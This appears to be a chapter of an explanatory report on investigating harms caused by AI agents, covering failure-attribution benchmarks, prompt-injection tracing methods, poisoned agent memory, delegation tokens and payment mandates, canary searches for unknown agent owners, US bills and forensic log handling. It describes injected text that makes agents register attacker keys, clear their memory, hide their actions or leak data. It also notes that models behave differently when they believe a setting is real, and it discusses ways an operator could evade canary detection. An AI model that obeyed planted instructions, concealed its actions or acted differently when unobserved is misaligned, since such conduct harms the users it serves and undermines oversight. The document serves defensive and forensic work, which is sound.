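Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full input each one received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21 percent of Who&When's cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with complete inputs, settings and working copies of the systems. The default method identified the right step in 30 percent of cases with everything available, 19 percent without the inputs, and 17 percent without the inputs and settings.

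The working copies also made it possible to replay a run from a suspected step, which raised the score from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, a smaller gain than the inputs had brought. If an investigator has time for only one, these results favour recovering the inputs the model received over setting up a replay, which needs those inputs anyway.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently from Who&When. Suppose one agent copies an account number wrongly and a second agent that checks payments fails to catch the error. Under Who&When's definition, the copying mistake is decisive because it came first and correcting it would have prevented the loss. Under TraceElephant's definition, the decisive step would be the failed check, since the system could still have recovered until then. Both answers are reasonable, so a report that names a single faulty step should include the definition used.

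Neither definition handles disputes about intent well. These benchmarks assume everyone agrees that the run failed, but if the user secretly wanted the payment, the run did not fail. They also assign fault only to the agents and have no label for an outsider who wrote an instruction.

### Finding the planted text

An investigator who suspects prompt injection can remove each piece of text in turn and see whether the output changes, but this test fails when either of two pieces would produce the output on its own. If two invoices contain the same hidden instruction, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear harmless.

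*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) identifies the texts that influenced a model's output by using attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one. The method averages only the highest weights in each text, because most words carry little information about the text's influence. It also repeats the measurement on random selections of the texts, so that two competing instructions are less often present together. On one set of questions with long contexts, 95 percent of the texts it flagged were malicious, and it found 95 percent of the malicious texts. An earlier method, TracLLM, scored 80 percent on both measures and took more than ten times as long.

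Outsiders can't see a commercial model's attention weights, so Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model as a substitute. The result shows which text would have influenced the substitute, which is a good lead but weaker evidence of what influenced the model that made the payment. They also warn against asking a model which texts it relied on, because an attacker can plant an instruction to name the wrong ones.

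Once an investigator has found the right document, the method in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) can narrow the search to a short passage, which is easier to trace to an author than a long document. It hides parts of the text and reruns the model, with smaller and smaller parts, until only the shortest passage that produces the result remains.

These methods explain one output, but an attack on an agent may take several steps. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it elsewhere. Text on the download page also makes the agent register an attacker's login key and, later, clear its own working memory. Between these steps, the agent continues the user's task. The malicious steps exchange no data, so a method that follows data from one tool call to the next can't link them.

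AgentTracer infers what the user allowed from the actions, targets and limits implied by the request. It marks every tool call that falls outside these bounds and traces it back to its origin. If the origin is outside material, the tool reports an injection. Otherwise, it treats the call as a possible misunderstanding or error by the agent.

The test data combined recorded attacks with 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls. In 94 percent of 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the exact line where the malicious text had entered the log, while seven other methods did so in 40 to 76 percent. On 100 logs without any attack, AgentTracer wrongly marked 3.5 percent of legitimate steps. It also marked 25 steps in which the agent had departed from its task without being attacked.

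Yao and colleagues did not trace those 25 steps back to a source, so they did not test whether the tool mistakes an agent's own error for an injection, the mistake that would matter most in a dispute. Suppose an agent reads a genuine invoice, confuses two suppliers and pays the wrong one. If the tool traced the payment back to the invoice, which is outside material, its rule would count the error as an injection. A person still has to open the document and check whether it contains an instruction.

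A forged invoice creates the reverse problem. When the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, AgentTracer lets the bill supply the payee and the amount, so a payment to a fraudster's account could pass as authorised. An investigator needs information about the recipient to recognise the fraud. *DriftNet* (2026) makes the same point about forwarded documents, since whether forwarding one is routine or theft depends on who the recipient is, which the text of the step does not show.

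### Poisoned memory that looks like a faulty model

Harmful text is harder to trace in stored memory than in an invoice because it may have arrived months earlier. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) placed misleading documents in the shared memory of small teams of agents, which then disclosed data they should have withheld. The researchers applied the three methods from Who&When to 64 cases in which they knew a planted document had caused the harm.

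One method identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases. Another identified the model in half and the memory in the other half, and the third was inconclusive in every case. A company that relied on the first method would retrain or replace its model, leave the document in place and see the problem return. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example of the same confusion, in which an automatic diagnosis of a memory attack named safety training as the main cause for one model and planning for another.

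The 64 wrong answers arose partly because Who&When's methods were not designed for this task. They look for a mistaken agent and step, and an agent that follows a false policy document may make no other mistake. Ahad and colleagues argue that session logs alone can never establish the cause, because a badly behaved model with a clean memory could have produced identical logs. The argument is logically correct, but an investigator can often do better in practice. In 59 of 65 cases in the same study, the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority, so anyone who read the reasoning would have known which document to examine.

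They also tried a removal test, taking suspect entries out of the memory one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and rerunning the system until the harm stopped. This identified the right entry in 21 of 24 cases (87.5 percent) and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. The test worked here, unlike in the simulated bank, because the harm recurred reliably for as long as the document stayed in memory.

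To repeat this test, an investigator needs a copy of the memory as it was on the day of the payment. If the user has since deleted a strange note about a supplier's new bank details, there may be nothing left to remove. Stopping the harm once doesn't prove that the cause is gone. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, that an agent may already have copied harmful material into other notes or procedures, which can bring the harm back later.

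### What laboratory logs leave out

These experiments rarely included an attacker who tried to mislead the investigator. AgentTracer assumes that the attacker cannot change the logs or the user's request, and that the agent's reasoning is recorded. Yun and colleagues did test concealment in 216 simulated banking runs. Planted text telling the agent to hide what it was doing reached it in 189 runs, but only eight of the 216 produced an incident. They also planned a harder test, in which an attacker's text would try to make the agent blame an innocent document. The conditions for delivering that text never arose in 214 runs, so it is unknown how well their readers would have handled it.

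The users in these tests are also honest, because the researchers write their requests and know what the requests mean. A real user might delete a message or plant the hostile text themselves. If they planted the text, a correct trace by AgentTracer would make them look like the victim.

Experiments also simplify the problem of missing records. Researchers remove one kind of record from a complete set and keep the original for scoring. In a real case, several kinds may be missing at once, and nobody has the complete set. OpenClaw's runtime log, for instance, may be gone after a day.

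Nobody stood to lose money in these experiments. When the labellers of Who&When disagreed about a faulty step, they talked until they reached a consensus, but experts for a bank and its customer may never agree. Anthropic's replays also showed that a model may act differently when it has clearer signs that its surroundings are real, so an agent's behaviour in a simulated bank may not predict what it does with a real account.

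### How people divide the blame

Even when the facts are clear, people have to decide how much each party contributed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a user gave an AI system a task and the system hacked into bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party had caused the loss and how much it was to blame.

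In the basic story, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. On average, participants rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss. They rated the user's blame at 45, which is high for someone who had made a harmless request. In the second experiment, the user explicitly asked for the hacking, and participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, 82 to 62. The user's blame rose to 87.

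Giving the AI still more independence barely changed its score as a cause. In a third version, the AI decided by itself that it wanted money and power, and it scored 78, almost the same as when the user had asked for money. The score depended on whether the user had chosen the harmful method. If jurors think similarly, the wording of the user's request will influence them much more than testimony about how autonomous the agent was.

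Participants also judged people more harshly than software for the same conduct. When an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it, the person scored about 83 as a cause and the AI about 57. The person also scored higher in the original version, where the person gave the order and the AI carried it out. A defendant who says the agent told them it was fine may therefore get little sympathy.

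Jurors would have a harder task than these participants, who learned from the story exactly what each party had done. The participants did not hear opposing experts, discuss the case or apply a standard of proof, and none of the stories involved a stranger's hidden instruction. Rating someone as a cause is also different from finding that they intended the result.

The experiments suggest that the way lawyers describe the software could affect a verdict. In the fourth experiment, the story included a developer who had failed to test the system's security. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and rated the user as less of one, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the fifth, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had still asked only for money, but the user's average score as a cause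 was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI. A defence lawyer would therefore have good reason to describe the software as many separate parts, and a prosecutor to describe it as a single assistant belonging to the defendant.

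## Records that show who authorised an agent and where its instructions came from

Investigators have to guess less if the software records an agent's authority and the sources of its inputs while the agent works. These records can show whether an agent made the $4,800 payment and whether the payment was within the limits the bookkeeper had set. The records are weaker evidence of what she understood when she set those limits.

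### Giving the agent its own identity

When an agent logs in to a bank account with a bookkeeper's password, the bank's log identifies only the bookkeeper. Sharing logins with agents has become common, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They recommend giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of the person or system that operates it. The bank's log could then show that the bookkeeper's agent, rather than the bookkeeper, made a payment.

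A separate identity also helps distinguish the agent from a thief who has stolen the bookkeeper's password, because the thief would appear in the log as the bookkeeper. But a thief who steals the agent's credential would appear as the agent. Many agents use a bearer token, like the one the coding agent found at PocketOS, which works for anyone who holds it. A safer design requires the agent to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key. Malware that can use the key on the agent's machine defeats this design too.

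A company can issue identities to the agents on its own systems, but a bank has little control over the software its customers choose. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is working on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage.

Knowing which agent made a payment does not show whether the user intended it, the model made an error or a prompt injection caused it. The same agent would use the same credential in all three cases.

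### One delegated request, field by field

OAuth, the most common standard for giving software limited access to an account, already has a way to identify both the user and the agent. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request in which software trades the tokens it has for a new one. Suppose the bookkeeper has logged in to her bank and her agent has a credential of its own. The agent could send the bank's authorisation server, which issues tokens, a request with these fields:

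| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Token exchange | Tells the server which kind of request this is |
| `subject_token` | The bookkeeper's token | Identifies the person whose rights the agent wants to use |
| `actor_token` | The agent's token | Identifies the software that will act |
| `audience` | The bank's payment service | Limits where the new token works |
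| `scope` | Create payments | Limits what the agent can do there |

Two more fields give the formats of the two tokens. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this customer. It then signs and returns a new token, in which the "sub" field identifies the bookkeeper and the "act" field identifies the agent. The new token also contains the audience, scope and expiry time. The payment service checks all of these before making a payment, and can copy both names into its log.

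The same standard allows a token without the "act" field. In an example from Token Protocol Explorer's *Token Exchange Impersonation*, Charlie gets a token for Bob's account that looks exactly like one Bob obtained himself. An investigator therefore can't assume that the bookkeeper herself obtained a token that names only her. The authorisation server's log may still show that an agent requested it.

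In longer chains, the agent's name can disappear along the way, for example when the agent hands the payment to a second agent or the bank passes the request through several internal services. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent these delegation relationships across different kinds of token. Raut, in *Transaction Tokens for Agents*, proposes carrying the agent's identity through every service involved in a transaction. Both are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and such drafts often lapse. A third IETF draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, which would have asked the user to consent to a specific named agent, has already expired.

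A token with the scope "create payments" covers a payment the bookkeeper wanted, a supplier mix-up and a hijacked transfer. A newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can limit a token to a stated amount and account. If the token allowed only a $4,800 payment to Northfield's usual account, the bank would refuse to use it to pay any other account, whether the cause was error or injection. But the bookkeeper would have to approve the details of each payment, which is much of the work she wanted the agent to do.

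### What a user signs in a payment mandate

A payment mandate is a delegation record that the user signs with a cryptographic key, usually stored on her phone. Google published a design for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. Google wrote it for online shopping, so the agent that buys printer paper illustrates it better than the one that pays invoices.

If the user is present, the merchant prepares and signs a cart that lists the goods, the price and the payee. Her phone displays the cart, and she signs it too. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance. It describes what she wants and can set conditions such as a price limit, a list of merchants and an expiry date. The card network and her bank also receive a separate mandate showing that an agent took part and whether she was present.

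Before accepting the order, the merchant or its payment processor checks that the signature matches the user's key, that the mandate has not expired and that the order fits the mandate's terms. The signature depends on the mandate's exact contents, so the check fails if someone changes one ream of paper to forty after the user signs.

Suppose hidden text on a web page makes the agent order forty printers. An intent mandate for paper costing up to $60 would show that the order was unauthorised, but not whether an attacker or the agent's own mistake caused it. If the mandate allowed "office equipment up to $10,000", the order might pass every check.

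A signed cart for forty printers would be much stronger evidence against the user, because an error or injection after she signed would be an unlikely explanation. But the signature proves only that her key was used to approve certain data. Someone else may have unlocked the phone, or she may have tapped "approve" without reading. The agent may also have drafted the terms of an intent mandate. If hidden text influenced the draft, the user's valid signature would be on the attacker's terms.

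An investigator can look for that kind of influence by comparing the user's original request with what she signed. The IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), another draft, would make this easier. It has separate fields for the operation the agent proposes and the operation the user authorises, and is meant to convey the original intent behind them. The IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) covers agents that pass work to one another. An authorisation server would sign a record of each handover, and the access token would carry the whole chain. With such a chain, the investigators at OpenAI could have seen more quickly which of its agents had assigned work to which others, but only if the agents had used the official channel instead of an improvised message board.

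### Labels that follow the data

Mandates and tokens record what an agent was allowed to do. To find out why it chose a particular account number, an investigator needs provenance. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for recording provenance. The model has three kinds of element. An entity is a thing, such as an invoice or an account number. An activity happens over time, such as preparing a payment. An agent in PROV can be any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

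Standard relations connect these elements. For the disputed payment, a PROV record might contain the following:

- The payment step *used* the bookkeeper's request, two invoices and a stored note.
- The payment order *was generated by* that step.
- The account number in the order *was derived from* the second invoice.
- The step *was associated with* the AI agent, which *acted on behalf of* the bookkeeper.
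- The second invoice *was attributed to* an unknown sender.

PROV's distinction between "used" and "was derived from" matters most here. An agent may read ten documents and copy a number from only one, so PROV does not treat everything an activity used as a source of what it produced. Ordinary agent logs mostly record use, and someone has to work out the derivation afterwards. PROV is also only a vocabulary, so a program can record that the agent acted on the bookkeeper's behalf without anyone having checked that she authorised it.

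A simpler scheme labels each input as user, system or outside material. The harness can attach these labels easily, but it is hard to work out which ones apply to a language model's output. Once the model has read the request, an invoice and a note, any word it writes may depend on all three. A cautious system would therefore have to label every payment as partly derived from outside material, including the ones the bookkeeper wanted.

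CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, avoids this problem by splitting the work. One model sees the user's request but no outside material, and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the outside material but can't use any tools. In the invoice example, the steps would be:

1. The first model writes a program that finds Northfield's invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and pays them.
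2. The second model reads the invoice and returns the two values.
3. The software that runs the program labels both values as coming from the invoice.
4. Before the payment, the same software checks the labels against a policy, such as "ask the user before paying an account number that came from an email".

The Frontier Model Forum notes that CaMeL enforces its policies when the program runs and does not rely on another AI model to detect attacks. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to make a second transfer, the first model never reads it, so no second transfer is added to the program. An investigator with CaMeL's records could therefore largely rule out a hidden instruction as the cause of an extra step.

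Planted text can still supply a false value. An account number would get the same label whether it came from a forged invoice, a genuine one or an invoice from the wrong supplier. The label narrows the search to one document if a binding connects it to the exact file. The investigator then has to find out who sent that document and compare it with the bookkeeper's request. If it is a genuine invoice from a supplier she didn't mention, model error is the likely explanation. If the invoice is forged and she asked for the payment herself, even accurate labels will not show whether she knew about the forgery.

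CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the test suite that includes the simulated bank, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. It has particular trouble when the right next step depends on what a document says, as with "do whatever the accountant's email asks", which is also the kind of request people most want an agent to handle.

Labels also have to stay attached to information when it is stored. If an agent summarises an invoice in its memory without keeping the label, a later session may treat the note as the system's own information. Check Point, which sells security software for agents, suggests recording the origin, trust level, purpose, freshness and sensitivity of each piece of context, as well as its influence on the agent's decisions. Software can record the origin automatically, but a label alone can't establish whether the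 context affected a decision.

### Canaries for an agent whose owner is unknown

All these records help only if the victim knows whose agent it was. Hugging Face did not know that in July 2026, and neither does a person who receives threatening messages from an unidentified agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify the account behind an agent that uses a model on a provider's servers. The provider can see the account but not the harm, so the method uses a canary, a recognisable signal that connects the account to the behaviour the victim saw.

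The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body places the canary in something the agent will read and notes the time. It then asks providers to search their logs from a narrow period around that time for the canary. A provider that finds a match can identify the session and account, then warn the owner, suspend the agent or preserve the transcript.

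The simplest canary is a unique string, such as a made-up reference code in a reply to the agent. If the operator does not filter the agent's input, an exact text search of the provider's logs finds the code. The code must first reach the model, and ordinary software that shortens web pages can remove it, so visible text and file names work better than hidden fields. Existing text can also work as a canary if it is long and unusual enough. For example, an investigator might be able to search for a distinctive passage from an invoice after it is paid, if the provider still has the logs and the time is known.

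An operator who wants to hide can rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which destroys exact strings. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Many sessions contain an angry caller, so one property identifies nobody. The authority therefore secretly picks a set K of k properties from a longer list. If D is the set of properties the provider detects in a session, the session matches when

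|D ∩ K| ≥ m,

meaning that it contains at least m of the chosen properties. The operator may know the whole list but not which properties the authority picked. To be certain of escaping, an operator facing a list of n properties must remove at least n − m + 1 of them. In the conversation test described below, with a list of 30 and m = 3, that means 28.

The researchers tested the method on synthetic conversations, on web pages and on an agent that solved hacking exercises. The table gives the results with five hidden properties. "Rephrased" means the operator reworded everything without knowing the list of properties, and "targeted" means the operator knew the list and rewrote each property it found.

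| Test | Found, no evasion | Found, rephrased | Found, targeted | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even the low false match rates in the last column can produce many false matches. If a provider had 10,000 unrelated conversations in the search period, a rate of 1.5 percent would produce about 150 false matches and at most one correct one. With nine hidden properties and a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 0.2 percent, or about 20 false matches, but the method found only 79 percent of the marked conversations. A semantic match therefore gives someone a lead to check but doesn't prove who owns the agent. The results for web pages and hacking exercises may be too favourable, because the marked examples were longer than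 the unmarked ones.

Targeted rewriting nearly defeated the method in conversations, where each property appears in only a few places. Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion hurts the agent's performance because the operator removes information the agent needs. With nine hidden properties, rewriting lowered detection only from 100 to 84.7 percent and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers. In separate tests with six properties, rewriting cut the share of hacking exercises the agent solved from 39 to 17 percent.

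An operator could also discard every session that has suspiciously many of the listed properties. In the tests, this would have discarded 84 percent of ordinary conversations, 46 percent of ordinary web pages and 43 percent of ordinary hacking sessions. A scraper might accept losing half its pages, since it can fetch others, but a fraudster would probably find it much harder to continue if they had to ignore most replies.

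An operator can avoid the protocol entirely by running a model on their own hardware. The protocol also depends on the provider being honest, and in the Hugging Face case the provider and the operator were the same company.

A match identifies an account, but the account holder is another victim if hidden text hijacked the agent. The search is still useful because it leads to the transcript, which may help an investigator tell whether the harm came from intent, error or injection. In the bookkeeper's case, the account is already known, so a canary would add little.

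### NIST's concept paper and two bills in Congress

No American law requires most of these records yet. In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how to link an agent's identity to a human's, how to keep a tamper-evident log of its actions and intent, and how to tie each action back to human authorisation. They also want to track where prompts and other inputs come from. The paper consists mostly of questions that the public was invited to answer.

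*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk in November, says the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST plans to demonstrate the methods with commercially available products and publish a practical guide. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback continuously, according to the centre's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. However, the first project covers only agents inside organisations and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, which, from the bank's point of view, include the bookkeeper's agent.

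The AI AGENT Act, which deals directly with consumers' agents, was released as a draft by Senator Mark Warner in June 2026 and introduced on 21 July as S. 5051 (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It is before the Commerce Committee. The bill would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers to give a user's chosen agent access "on the same terms as a user". The company behind the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. NIST would identify or develop standards for limited, revocable delegation credentials and for auditable records of what agents do. A summary of the draft, *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner), adds that an agent should make clear to websites that it has valid authorisation.

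Under the June draft in the U.S. Senate, an agent must keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request. The duty doesn't cover the material that led to those actions, so a record could satisfy it without showing an investigator whether hidden text caused a payment. It also exempts records the user has told the agent to delete. Users could therefore erase evidence that they wanted the harmful act, or evidence that would clear them.

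The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the bill as introduced gives agents a separate "door" into a platform and does not address agents that control the user's own browser. Perplexity's Comet works that way, so Amazon might still struggle to tell agents from people in its logs under the bill. The bill also doesn't determine who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials makes a mistake or follows planted instructions.

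Goodman (2026), a law professor, doubts in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the technology is ready, because reliable records of what an agent did and why do not yet exist. This is a good objection to requiring records of why an agent acted, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to the action. It is weaker against requiring records of tool calls, sources and permissions, which some software already keeps. Goodman also argues that legal requirements can advance the technology if the institutions enforcing them are strong enough.

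Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, and revoking its access, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The standards would also cover detecting prompt injection. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that they would include tamper-proof logs and that NIST would have a year to write them. They would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. An inventory of its agents could help a company find out which one deleted its database, but it would help a bank less with a customer's agent, which runs on a machine the bank doesn't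 manage.

### Privacy, cost and surveillance

A full provenance record of one payment could include much of the bookkeeper's mailbox, her suppliers' prices and messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring agents without compromising users' privacy as an unsolved research problem. A partial solution is to store the labels with a hash of each document (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and leave the document itself with the user. Anyone can then check whether an invoice she later produces is the one the agent read, but if she has deleted it, the hash will not reveal what it contained. Different parties also need different records. A merchant, for example, can check a mandate without seeing the conversation that led to it.

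Cost is a more serious objection for small businesses and individuals than for banks. Someone has to issue and cancel credentials, write policies for systems such as CaMeL and respond to their prompts. Under the June draft in the U.S. Senate, a person who runs an agent for their own use also counts as a provider, so the bookkeeper might have to register with the FTC before her own copy of OpenClaw could use a platform's new interface. The draft would let the FTC accept self-attestation, which could reduce the paperwork.

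NIST replies to the cost objection that many of the necessary standards already exist, and accepts that the secure option also has to be easy for consumers. It mentions approved "flight plans", which let a user agree to a series of actions at once and could reduce interruptions. A sensible compromise would be to keep detailed provenance for payments, deletions and outgoing messages, and much less for an agent that only reads a calendar. But a theft may begin with a harmless-looking step, such as saving a note about a supplier's new bank account, so changes to the agent's memory need detailed records too.

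The surveillance objection is strongest against canaries. A government could use the same search to find the owner of an agent that criticises it or collects public records about it. Chocron and colleagues reply that only authorised bodies could make requests, that providers would log and review each one, and that the search would stay inside the provider. Ordinary users would not have to identify themselves in advance. These safeguards reduce the risk, but they depend on the people running the system. A court or ministry with the power to order searches could make a provider look for a journalist's agent. Each false match may also lead an employee to read a stranger's conversation.

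A government agency that keeps a register of agents could also come under political pressure and delay or cancel the registration of an agent it disliked. Goodman argues that the AI AGENT Act may assume the FTC is more independent than it is, since the Supreme Court confirmed in 2026 that the President can fire the commissioners of independent agencies. Delegated tokens are less exposed to this risk because a bank can issue and check them without a central register, and the only new information the bank gets is which agent its customer uses.

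## Keeping agent logs usable as evidence in court

Transcripts, mandates and provenance labels are useful to a court only if someone copies them before they are lost, and if the person relying on them can show that nobody changed them afterwards. In the bookkeeper's case, some records of the $4,800 payment could be lost within a day, and the companies that hold the rest may prefer different explanations of the payment.

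### The first hours

Investigators usually collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with what will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this order to AI systems. Its list of nine layers starts with the memory of the chips that run the model, which may change within a single request. The context sent to the model comes next, then network traffic and the working memory of the machine running the agent software. Logs, document stores and the agent's saved memory last longer. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data are the most stable.

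Nobody can usually recover the top layers after the event unless some software was already recording them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise investigators to begin with the most volatile evidence they can actually reach. If the bookkeeper runs OpenClaw on her own computer, a sensible order would be:

1. **Stop further harm without restarting the agent.** She should ask the bank to end the agent's access and disconnect the computer from the network. Asking the agent what happened would add new material to the records, and a restart would delete runtime logs more than 24 hours old.
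2. **Ask the provider and the bank to preserve their records.** This takes minutes, and their deletion schedules keep running in the meantime. The request should give the account, the session, the model and the time of the payment, including the time zone.
3. **Save the message or page the agent read.** An email needs its full headers and attachments. A web page needs a saved copy with the address and time, because its owner can change it at any moment.
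4. **Copy the computer.** An examiner with the right tools would copy working memory first, then the runtime logs and the record of what the model received, then the transcripts, memory files, schedules and settings.
5. **Record the model version.** The transcript may contain the model's exact name, which the provider should confirm in writing.

Two people could do several of these steps at once. Deciding whether to switch the computer off is harder, because doing so stops any malware but also erases working memory and may lock an encrypted disk.

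A web page saved later, even if genuine, may not match what the agent read, because some sites show different content to software and to people. The tool result in the transcript is better evidence of what the agent received, while the live page may help identify who published the content.

A provider may also update or retire the model without telling anyone, so an examiner who replays the payment a month later may be testing a different model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between the agent's behaviour and the model version, settings and retrieved material that produced it. A model name in a transcript isn't enough, because it doesn't show settings that the provider may have changed on its servers.

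### Copying the evidence under ISO/IEC 27037

ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard published in 2012, describes how to handle digital evidence before anyone analyses it. It has four steps:

- **Identification** means finding the devices and accounts that may hold evidence, recording their condition and deciding what to secure first. For the bookkeeper, these could include a laptop, a rented server, a phone with a linked chat account and the provider's systems.
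- **Collection** means taking a device away to a controlled place.
- **Acquisition** means copying the data, recording the method and checking that the copy matches the source.
- **Preservation** means protecting the originals and copies from change and keeping the chain of custody.

An examiner may acquire data without collecting the device, which is the only realistic choice when the agent runs on a rented server. The custody record should identify each item and list who had access to it, when, where and why. It should also describe any unavoidable change, give the reason for it and name the person responsible. Recording changes is important with agents because copying a running system may alter it.

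Under the standard, a second examiner should also be able to get the same result by following the same steps. This is possible with a disk copy but not always with a live agent, whose database may have grown before the second examiner arrives. The first examiner should then explain why waiting was impossible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider such standards a useful foundation but note that the standards do not describe prompts, retrieved context or tool-call records in detail.

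Examiners check a copy by computing its hash, or fingerprint. If the hash still matches at trial, the copy has not changed since the examiner made it. But examiners can't use the match to rule out changes in the months before the copy was made, and that earlier period caused problems for the prosecution of Julian Green. They can detect earlier changes only if the software computes hashes while it writes the log.

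### A hash chain with three entries

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. If eᵢ is the entry and H the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the payment amount, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the agent made three payments and the chain starts from 0.

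| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 | 7 × 0 + 250 = 250 | 250 |
| 2 | $4,800 | 7 × 250 + 4,800 = 6,550 | 550 |
| 3 | $75 | 7 × 550 + 75 = 3,925 | 925 |

If someone later changes the second payment to $480, its fingerprint should be 230, not 550, so a check fails at that entry. The forger could replace 550 with 230, but then the check fails at the third entry, whose fingerprint should now be 685. If the forger changes that fingerprint too, the chain has no internal errors.

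An earlier copy of the last fingerprint, 925, exposes the forgery if it is held by someone the forger can't influence. The software might send the latest fingerprint to the bank or to a timestamping service every few minutes. Without an outside copy, anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it. They can also cut off the end, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. Even with outside copies, entries written since the last one are unprotected.

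With the toy function, changing $4,800 to $5,800 leaves the fingerprint at 550, because only the last three digits count. Real functions avoid this flaw. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same fingerprint.

Even a perfect chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the harness records "user approved" whenever an approval window closes, even when the window times out, the chain will preserve a false approval. Malware that controls the harness could also write false entries.

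A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that never reached the log. Suppose the agent runs a script that makes a payment. The log may contain only "ran script", and every hash will still match. Numbered entries and regular "still running" messages can show that logging stopped for a while, but not that something bypassed it. An investigator has to look for such events in a record that someone else made, such as the bank's log.

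### Who holds which evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigators by what they can obtain. Someone with full access has the model's weights, training data and internal records. Partial access covers the logs, prompts, documents and tool calls around the model, but not the model itself. An investigator with outside-only access sees what went into the system and what came out. The researchers call these white-box, grey-box and black-box access. In the bookkeeper's case, they would look roughly like this:

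| Holder | Access | Evidence it may have | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that developed and runs the model | Full | Server logs, exact model version, weights, training records | Events on the user's machine outside the session |
| Bookkeeper, or a company running the agent | Partial | Transcripts, memory files, settings, tool results | Weights and the provider's internal settings |
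| Bank | Outside-only | Logins, payment requests, security checks | The user's request and the material the agent read |

A company that sells an agent built on another developer's model may have access to only some of the agent's logs, so an investigator may need records from both companies.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical case to show why access matters. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer traces the steering, with high confidence, to corrupted training examples. The firm finds that a suspicious document in its own store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator can show only that the assistant systematically behaved harmfully, and by then the developer has updated the model.

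In that story, the victims have the least access to the evidence that explains the harm. This is less certain in the bookkeeper's case. If hidden text in an invoice caused the payment, the most useful evidence is the invoice and the context, both of which may be on her computer. The weights would add little, but full access matters more if she suspects a defect in the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their process as a starting point and have not tested it on a set of real investigations.

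### When the provider may be liable

The provider has the best server records but may also have a reason to prefer one explanation. It could face a claim if the model made an error, but probably not if the bookkeeper asked for the payment. Its staff decide which records to search for, how to describe them and, unless someone objects, when to delete them.

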